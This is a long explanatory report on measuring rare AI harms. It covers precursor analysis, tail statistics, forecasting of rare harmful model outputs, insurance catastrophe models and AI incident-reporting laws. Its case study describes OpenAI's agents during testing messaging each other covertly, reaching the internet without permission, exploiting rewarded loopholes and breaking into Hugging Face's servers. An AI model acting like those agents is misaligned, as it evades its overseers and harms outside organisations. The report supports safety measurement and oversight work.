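Outside records provide useful information about failures that happen to one user or one car at a time, as long as people notice and report them. They provide very little about failures that affect every copy of the AI at once, need a rare trigger, or become possible only when the AI gains new powers. To assess those, an analyst needs evidence about how the system works, or about smaller failures with the same cause.

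One disaster would be much more informative about the rate than the years without one. If people had expected 0.004 disasters by now, the chance of seeing one would have been about 1 in 250, so if one happened, they would have good reason to think the rate was far higher than they had assumed.

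## Near misses and small failures as warnings of large ones

Disasters happen too rarely for a count of them to give a reliable rate, but records hold many smaller failures and near misses. If the ratio of small failures to large ones were constant, an analyst could estimate how many disasters to expect by counting the small failures. Factory safety managers have used this idea since the 1930s, and nuclear engineers later developed a more careful version. Both versions work only if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones.

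### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance, published a ratio based on insurers' data. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that, under this ratio, 300 of every 330 similar accidents cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with near misses at the bottom. Many concluded that halving the near misses would halve the major injuries.

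The ratio of minor to major injuries varies. A later version of the accident triangle has 10 minor injuries for each major one instead of 29. The ratio also differs between companies, and between medication errors, emergency department visits and British road accidents.

Waymo's crashes give a similar result. Human drivers covering the same miles would have about one crash with a serious injury or death for every 18 injury crashes. An analyst who applied that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about 10 serious ones, but Waymo had 3. One likely reason is that almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which tend to be less severe than collisions at intersections.

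The safety consultant Thomas Krause gave The Safety Mag an example of why injury counts can be a poor measure of danger. One worker falls off a railcar and gets a bruise, and another gets the same bruise by bumping into someone in a hallway. Both injuries look the same in the log, but only the fall could easily have killed someone. Preventing hallway collisions would improve the company's figures without preventing any deaths. In the same way, a developer could stop its chatbot from inventing legal citations without changing the chance that its agents break into a bank's computer systems.

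### Precursor analysis

Nuclear regulators look at what each event could have become. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that reviews reported events at power plants and picks out precursors, events that could have led to damage to the reactor core. For each one, analysts work out which safeguards remained and how likely those were to fail. They can then add up the results:

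**expected disasters = sum, over all recorded events, of the chance that each would have become a disaster**

In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the Commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, so the event adds 0.006 to the sum.

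The same plant had a more important warning in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the core.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the method might work for AI. A hospital network uses AI agents to manage its records, and the disaster is the permanent loss of all the records. In a year, the network logs three kinds of event, each with a different cause.

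| Event | Number | Chance that each would have become the disaster | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document make an agent try to delete records, and a permission check blocks it | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 |
| An agent misunderstands a request and deletes a database, which staff restore from a backup | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.010 |
| A faulty update makes every agent at one hospital delete files until an engineer turns them off | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.020 |
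| Total | 321 | | 0.033 |

The estimate is 0.033 disasters a year, or about one every 30 years. This is far more informative than knowing only that a year passed without a disaster, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate of up to 3 a year. But 61% of the estimate comes from a single event, and its 1 in 50 chance of becoming a disaster is a judgement. If the chance were 1 in 5, the estimate would be one disaster about every 5 years, and if it were 1 in 500, one about every 67 years. The estimate would also be too low if some near misses went unrecorded.

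Adding up precursors can count the same risk twice. Suppose agents make 100 dangerous attempts, a permission check misses 10% of them, and the backup fails in 10% of the cases the check missed, so we would expect one disaster. Counting all 100 attempts at 1% each gives the right answer, and so does counting the 10 missed attempts at 10% each. But counting the 90 blocked attempts at 1% and the 10 missed ones at 10% gives 1.9. To avoid this, the analyst has to pick one stage and count every attempt that reached it.

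For AI, the hardest part is estimating the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. Engineers know from thousands of tests how often a pump fails to start. Unlike a pump, an AI agent that meets one barrier may try another route, and may keep trying for days. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates as if the failures were independent could therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

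### Extrapolating from the size of losses

Another approach uses the sizes of recorded losses to estimate how often larger ones will occur. This is the subject of extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to decide how high to build flood defences. A common model for losses above some high threshold u is

**chance that a loss above u is also above x = (u ÷ x)^α**

The number α is called the tail index. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare. If α is 1, they are only ten times as rare, which statisticians call a heavier tail.

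To estimate α, an analyst can divide the number of losses above u by the sum of ln(loss ÷ u). Suppose u is $1 million and an insurer has had five AI losses above it: $1.2, $1.5, $2, $4 and $20 million. The estimate is 5 ÷ 5.66 = 0.88, or 4 ÷ 2.67 = 1.5 without the $20 million loss. Including that one loss raises the estimated chance that the next loss above $1 million exceeds $10 billion about 300-fold, from 1 in a million to about 1 in 3,400.

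Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. If α is 1 or less, the model has no finite average, so the average of the recorded losses keeps jumping upwards as more losses are recorded. If α is 1.1, a finite average exists, but half of the expected cost comes from losses more than 1,000 times the threshold, and only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. An insurer with 100 claims has a 95% chance of having seen no loss that large, so it would probably set its prices far too low.

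Trout and colleagues think the tail of AI losses may be getting heavier, because cases have gone from a small airline refund to wrongful death suits. They warn that when one loss can exceed all the others combined, selling more policies no longer spreads the risk. The concern is reasonable, but the record loss would grow with the number of incidents even if the tail stayed the same. If the tail exponent α is 1, four times as many incidents make the typical largest loss four times as large. The airline refund also became famous because it was an early case, and was surely not the largest AI loss of its year.

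A curve fitted to past losses can't account for a danger that works differently from everything in the data. A century of river levels can help estimate how high a very rare rainstorm would raise the water, but not how high it would rise if a dam upstream collapsed. Likewise, losses from agents that delete the wrong files are little help in estimating losses from agents that work together to break into other companies.

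### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Developers can apply the same statistics to a model's behaviour before anyone is harmed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses in 99.9% of attempts still has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. They measure this chance for each test query and look at how the highest chance grows as they add queries. If p is the chance for the most dangerous of n queries, they expect

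**−log(p) = C ÷ n^k**

They find C and k from the ten most dangerous test queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Someone could then fairly easily obtain a behaviour that testers would almost never see.

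The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

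Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because repeatedly sampling whole answers took too much compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less. It samples from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely as in the original model, the original's rate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate of that size from 500 answers.

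Their results also show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests a model will eventually answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When the researchers sent each request 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer. The chance of a harmful answer also depends on wording. For one request to another model, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised that chance from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

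Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst case among queries they had set aside. But the test was easy, because the set-aside group was only 2.3 times as large as the one they used for the forecast, and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as precursor analysis does. They send a model random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, create variations of them, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages and a fifth of the last group produce the rare event, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 responses and worked on commercial models without access to their inner workings. But it has so far measured only excessively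 long or repetitive answers, and its prompts are artificial. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

The OpenAI method that replays real conversations comes closest to forecasting real use. Williams and colleagues found that most of its forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate, but overall the method did no better than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. They also aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 75,000 times a day.

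All of these forecasts are for a behaviour chosen in advance or one found in replies to separate prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries will be the same kind as the test queries, and they tested their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in use. None of these methods would likely have forecast the most serious AI intrusion of 2026, in which hundreds of agents influenced one another.

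### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

During their July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

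| Date | What happened | Who appears to have known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for other agents, though they were supposed to work separately | Nobody |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
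| 4–5 July | Agent activity made an internal service fail, and OpenAI opened a security investigation | The security team, whose leaders didn't know about the agents' message board |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
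| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its own agents with the intrusion | OpenAI, which told the public on 21 July |

These signs were more like the fall from the railcar than the bump in the hallway, because the agents had already communicated without permission and reached the internet, and the intrusion depended on both. OpenAI searched old logs with monitoring tools it had improved after the intrusion. It found that these behaviours had become more common during a training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

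Almost none of this was visible from outside. A newspaper or incident database couldn't have recorded an alert that only on-call staff saw. There were a few public traces, such as the edits to the chemistry wiki, but the press didn't report them until September. Even OpenAI hadn't put the evidence together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

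Reporting laws would probably not have revealed the signs either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which proposes making companies report near misses, notes that California officials said the intrusion itself fell below the state's reporting threshold. If so, an unauthorised message in May surely fell below it too. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's duties apply once a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible was only for internal use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

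These warnings are easy to overrate after the fact. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but it has published the signs that came before a serious intrusion, not all the similar alerts that led to nothing. If one in 200 such alerts comes before an intrusion, each deserves a quick investigation but is weak evidence that an intrusion is coming. If one in three does, staff should stop the test immediately. A precursor analysis would need all the alerts, including the harmless ones.

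It would also need to estimate how much worse the intrusion could have been. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents stopped running. They couldn't establish why the agents stopped, but thought OpenAI had probably ended those tests without realising what the agents were doing (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). If that is right, luck played a large part, and the chance of a worse outcome was probably substantial. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that chance.

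Outsiders would find such an estimate hard to make. Kahn reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the internal model, and that OpenAI hadn't kept about 10% of the agents' logs. Analysts who use public databases have even less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that these databases usually lack the activity logs and written reasoning that could show why an agent failed. Without them, an analyst can't tell whether two similar incidents have the same cause.

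The intrusion also shows that forecasts based on separate queries can miss risks that arise when agents share information. More than 1,200 agents used the message board, and more than 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent's discovery made the next agent's success more likely, so testing one agent at a time, even a million times, would not have measured this risk.

### Catastrophe models and shared dependence

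Insurers have long had to price disasters for which they have few claims. A century of records contains only a few direct hits by major hurricanes on any one city, and most of today's buildings weren't there for the early ones. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which usually work as follows:

1. Modellers simulate thousands of possible events and give each a yearly probability.
2. They estimate which policyholders each event would affect and how much damage it would do.
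3. They apply the terms of the policies to find the insurer's loss.
4. They calculate how likely the year's total is to exceed any given amount. The "1-in-100-year loss" is the amount it has a 1% chance of exceeding.

Trout and colleagues want insurers and modelling firms to build such models for AI agents, because many businesses depend on the same few suppliers. Three model providers dominate, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that agents use. A court ruling that expands developers' liability could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, without any technical failure.

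Past claims would be misleading here, as an invented example shows. An insurer covers 9,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays for about 90 a year, and rarely for more than 120. Now suppose half of the risk comes from shared flaws. Three model providers each serve 3,000 of the businesses, and each provider has a 0.5% chance per year of a flaw that causes a loss for all its customers. The long-run average is still about 90 losses a year, but a typical year has only about 45, and a year with a shared flaw has more than 3,000.

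This insurer has an 86% chance of going ten years without a shared flaw. A risk estimate based on its claims would then be half the true figure, and the first bad year would cost more than $3 billion. More customers wouldn't help if they all used the same three providers.

A catastrophe model would include the bad year, but its results depend heavily on the probability the modellers choose. If each provider has a 0.5% chance of a flaw, the insurer's 1-in-100-year loss is about $3 billion, but at 0.3% it is less than $70 million, because a shared flaw then occurs in slightly fewer than 1% of years. No claims record could show which probability is right. The model is still useful for estimating how much a flaw would cost and whether the insurer could survive it, since neither requires knowing how often flaws occur.

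The danger is smaller because providers run several models with different weaknesses, and many businesses can switch to another provider if one fails. Switching helps in an outage, but it can't recover money that an agent has already sent to a criminal. Some attacks might also work on models from every provider.

For now, insurers limit their exposure mostly by excluding failures at the large model providers and capping cover at tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues argue that they could do better, since nuclear insurers were pricing accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little claims data. They give much of the credit to engineers who inspected the plants. The precedent is encouraging, but a reactor changes much less between inspections than an AI agent does. Insurers would also need to know how many of their customers' agents depend on the same models, cloud services and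 software tools, which Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks.

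## Reporting duties and shared data that would improve the estimates

Laws in the EU, California and New York require AI companies to report serious incidents. None requires a company to report how much people used the system that failed, so the reports can improve the numerator of a harm rate but not the denominator. The laws also leave out most harms and nearly all near misses, and the public will see few of the reports.

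### What the laws require

| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk uses, such as hiring) | Not in practice | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities or, for some systems, the AI Office |
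| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents, could eventually improve estimates of harm rates the most. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One example of such a breach is hiring software rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. News databases miss most discrimination of this kind. *Article 73* also lets a company send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which should reduce delays.

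Companies don't have to file these reports yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone Article 73 by name, but the article appears to apply to no one until those rules take effect, because no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

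Even then, systems already on the market will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If half of all hiring decisions still involve exempt software, dividing the reports by all decisions would make the harm rate look about half as high as it is. Injuries from AI medical devices will mostly go into separate files, because under Article 73 their makers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

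Article 55 already applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those that signed the EU's code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The updates help with counting because it is often unclear at the time of the first report whether the AI caused the harm. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and nobody is required to combine or publish them.

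The AI Office could get exposure data for most AI products whose developer also built the underlying model. The 2026 regulation lets the office demand information about these products and order the company to keep its records. That should cover the number of conversations or tasks, though the office may use the figures only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission must also publish a template by September 2027 for the plans under which companies monitor high-risk systems in use. If the template required a count of decisions, regulators could divide the number of serious incidents reported under Article 73 by that count to estimate an incident rate.

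California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which take the most computing power to train. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The threshold for reporting is high. A catastrophe qualifies, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Theft of a model or loss of control over one qualifies only if someone is killed or injured. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls also qualifies if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

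Members of the public can report incidents too, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's, according to Counsel Stack. Outsiders can't obtain either kind of report through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor will see them, perhaps with trade secrets blacked out, and that the office will start reporting on the incidents in 2027.

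New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. These developers must report an incident if they reasonably believe one has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York's count should therefore be more complete but include more false alarms. The same companies will often report the same incident to both states, so adding the two counts would count those incidents twice.

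### What the thresholds leave out

California's count of AI incidents under SB 53 omits the Hugging Face intrusion, one of the most informative AI failures of the year. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. It had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

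If California's first summary lists no incidents, that could mean that none qualified or that companies didn't report those that did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and wants developers to monitor for such incidents. Including conduct that "could" do this would bring in some near misses, and monitoring would make companies more likely to notice intrusions. The change wouldn't improve estimates of harm to ordinary users, such as harm from dangerous medical advice.

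OpenAI filed a report in Europe about the German wiki that its agents had filled with posts. The European Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it isn't clear that any of the code's deadlines applied.

### Reports that explain causes but give no rate

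In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and alerts the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

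A pilot might report to NASA that they were tired and followed an instruction meant for a flight with a similar call sign. Because reporting is voluntary, such reports can't show how often this happens, even though the FAA knows how many flights there are. NASA warns against using them to infer how common a problem is.

Aviation can estimate incident rates where nearly all incidents are reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of commercial aircraft's collisions with birds and other wildlife end up in the FAA's reporting systems. Correcting for the rest adds only 10% to the count, and dividing by the number of flights gives a rate. Most of the reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. AI incidents may need several channels too, since the developer, the business using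 an agent and the owner of a damaged server each see a different part of the failure.

In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read malpractice claims that insurers had closed and recorded what went wrong on a standard form. The project had no exposure data, but an early study found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had stopped unexpectedly during spinal anaesthesia. Such cases were too rare for most hospitals to notice a pattern. By 1990 the reviewers had found that breathing problems accounted for about a third of 1,541 claims, and that 85% of the breathing-related claims involved death or brain damage.

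Trout and colleagues write that the project led to best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. The evidence is mixed. The society adopted patient-monitoring standards in 1986, before most of the project's results appeared. Cheney and colleagues (2006) studied the project's claims from 1975 to 2000 and found that the share involving death or brain damage fell, but the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of monitors for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. However, breathing problems caused a smaller share of these injuries once the monitors were in use, as one would expect if the monitors helped. In a randomised trial of 20,802 patients, Moller and colleagues (1993) found that oxygen monitors detected far more cases of low oxygen but didn't reduce complications overall, and deaths were too rare for the trial to detect a change.

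The project probably helped doctors work out what to fix, though nobody can say how many lives it saved. Insurers could try the same with AI agents. A hundred claims over deleted databases might show, for example, that most of the agents involved had permissions they didn't need.

### Proposals for AI

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. Most of them would improve some part of an estimate.

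| Recommendation | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The events that a precursor analysis needs |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Failures like the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Causes, and how much worse the event could have been |
| Make it easier to trace actions to an agent | Harms that victims now blame on human hackers |
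| Specify which data developers must keep | Logs in which to look for unnoticed victims |
| Try out safe harbours, which limit penalties for companies that report early | A higher reporting probability |
| Make developers fix failures and share the lessons | Fewer failures, but little new data for a rate |

The Hugging Face case illustrates why investigations need to be independent. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

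None of the seven recommendations would require companies to report how much their AI systems are used. Without usage figures, a file of near misses couldn't be used to calculate a rate, which is also the weakness of NASA's reports. For tests, developers could easily provide the equivalent figure by publishing the number of runs, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its models' intrusions.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with policyholders' private data in a standard format. They also propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on NASA's. Estimates of harm rates would improve more if insurance regulators collected market-wide figures on AI cover, as Trout and colleagues also suggest. These figures might include the number of policies in force and the loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that goes to pay claims.

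If insurers reported 20,000 AI policies and 60 claims in a year, the claim rate would be 3 per 1,000 policies. Nobody can calculate the actual rate today. It would still be a crude measure, because one policy might cover a shop with a single chatbot and another a bank with 10,000 agents. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to work with model developers to track how much each policyholder uses AI, which could eventually give a rate per task.

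Trout and colleagues argue that insurers who keep their data private would not hold an advantage for long, because AI changes too quickly. But pooled data would go out of date just as fast, so insurers would have to contribute claims while they were still open, instead of waiting for them to close as the anaesthetists did.

The OECD's common reporting framework would make records easier to combine. It lists 29 pieces of information for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission (2025) seeks to align with the framework "wherever possible" in its draft guidance on Article 73. Shared fields would help analysts remove duplicates and match incidents for a capture–recapture estimate, but they would not add records of harms that nobody reports.

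### Cost, secrecy and lawsuits

Reporting costs money, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because compliance proved more burdensome than expected. Exposure data should be cheap for large developers to provide, since they already log every message. Investigating every near miss would be expensive, but auditing a random sample, as in the earlier hospital example, would cost far less. Cost is a stronger objection to requiring reports from a small clinic that uses another company's software and has no staff to review its logs.

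Detailed reports can also expose trade secrets, private conversations or methods that attackers could copy. Calculating a harm rate doesn't require these details, so regulators could keep them for investigators and publish the number of incidents and the amount of use each quarter, by severity and type of system. There are so few frontier developers that even a count might reveal which company had the incident. That doesn't seem a good enough reason to withhold it, since California already names each self-driving company when it publishes collisions and test miles.

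Companies also worry that a report will become evidence in a lawsuit. The Commission has clarified that reporting an incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protects companies only modestly, because a report can still lead a victim's lawyer to other evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers make an upfront payment and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

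Legal protection for people who report mistakes can greatly increase the number of reports. Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for reporting their own mistakes until a law passed in 2001 protected them. Reports then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system, an increase far too large to be explained by flying becoming more dangerous. For AI, a safe harbour should protect the act of reporting without cancelling the company's liability for the harm, because victims could otherwise lose their compensation.

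### When reports have consequences

If regulators or customers judge companies by the number of incidents they report, the companies have a reason to report fewer. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury records of 38 construction contractors with the injuries their workers described. Contractors with a poor safety climate had failed to record 81% of injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one. If workers in both groups had been injured at the same rate, the recorded rate would have been almost three times as high for the contractors with a good safety climate (0.53 ÷ 0.19 = 2.8).

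A company that cared only about money would report an incident if

**cost of reporting < chance that the incident comes out anyway × penalty for hiding it**

If reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and for the largest developers 3% is far more than $50 million. The risk to its reputation may also deter a company from hiding an incident, perhaps more than California's fine does.

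Fines don't help with incidents that a developer hasn't noticed. Because SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, a developer that never searches its logs may have nothing to report. Large fines also discourage the candid reports that engineers learn from. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, since the two goals often call for opposite designs. They suggest separate systems. AI could have a confidential reporting system like NASA's alongside mandatory reports to a regulator.

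Random audits would make mandatory reports more useful by measuring the share of incidents that each developer reports. Suppose developer A reports 40 incidents in 2 billion conversations and developer B reports 90 in 9 billion. That is 20 incidents per billion conversations for A and 10 for B, so A appears twice as dangerous. Auditors then search random samples of both developers' logs and estimate that A reported 80% of its incidents and B only 20%. The corrected rates are 25 per billion for A and 50 for B, so B is twice as dangerous. Ranking developers by the corrected rate would remove much of the reward for under-reporting, provided the law also stops them from deleting logs.
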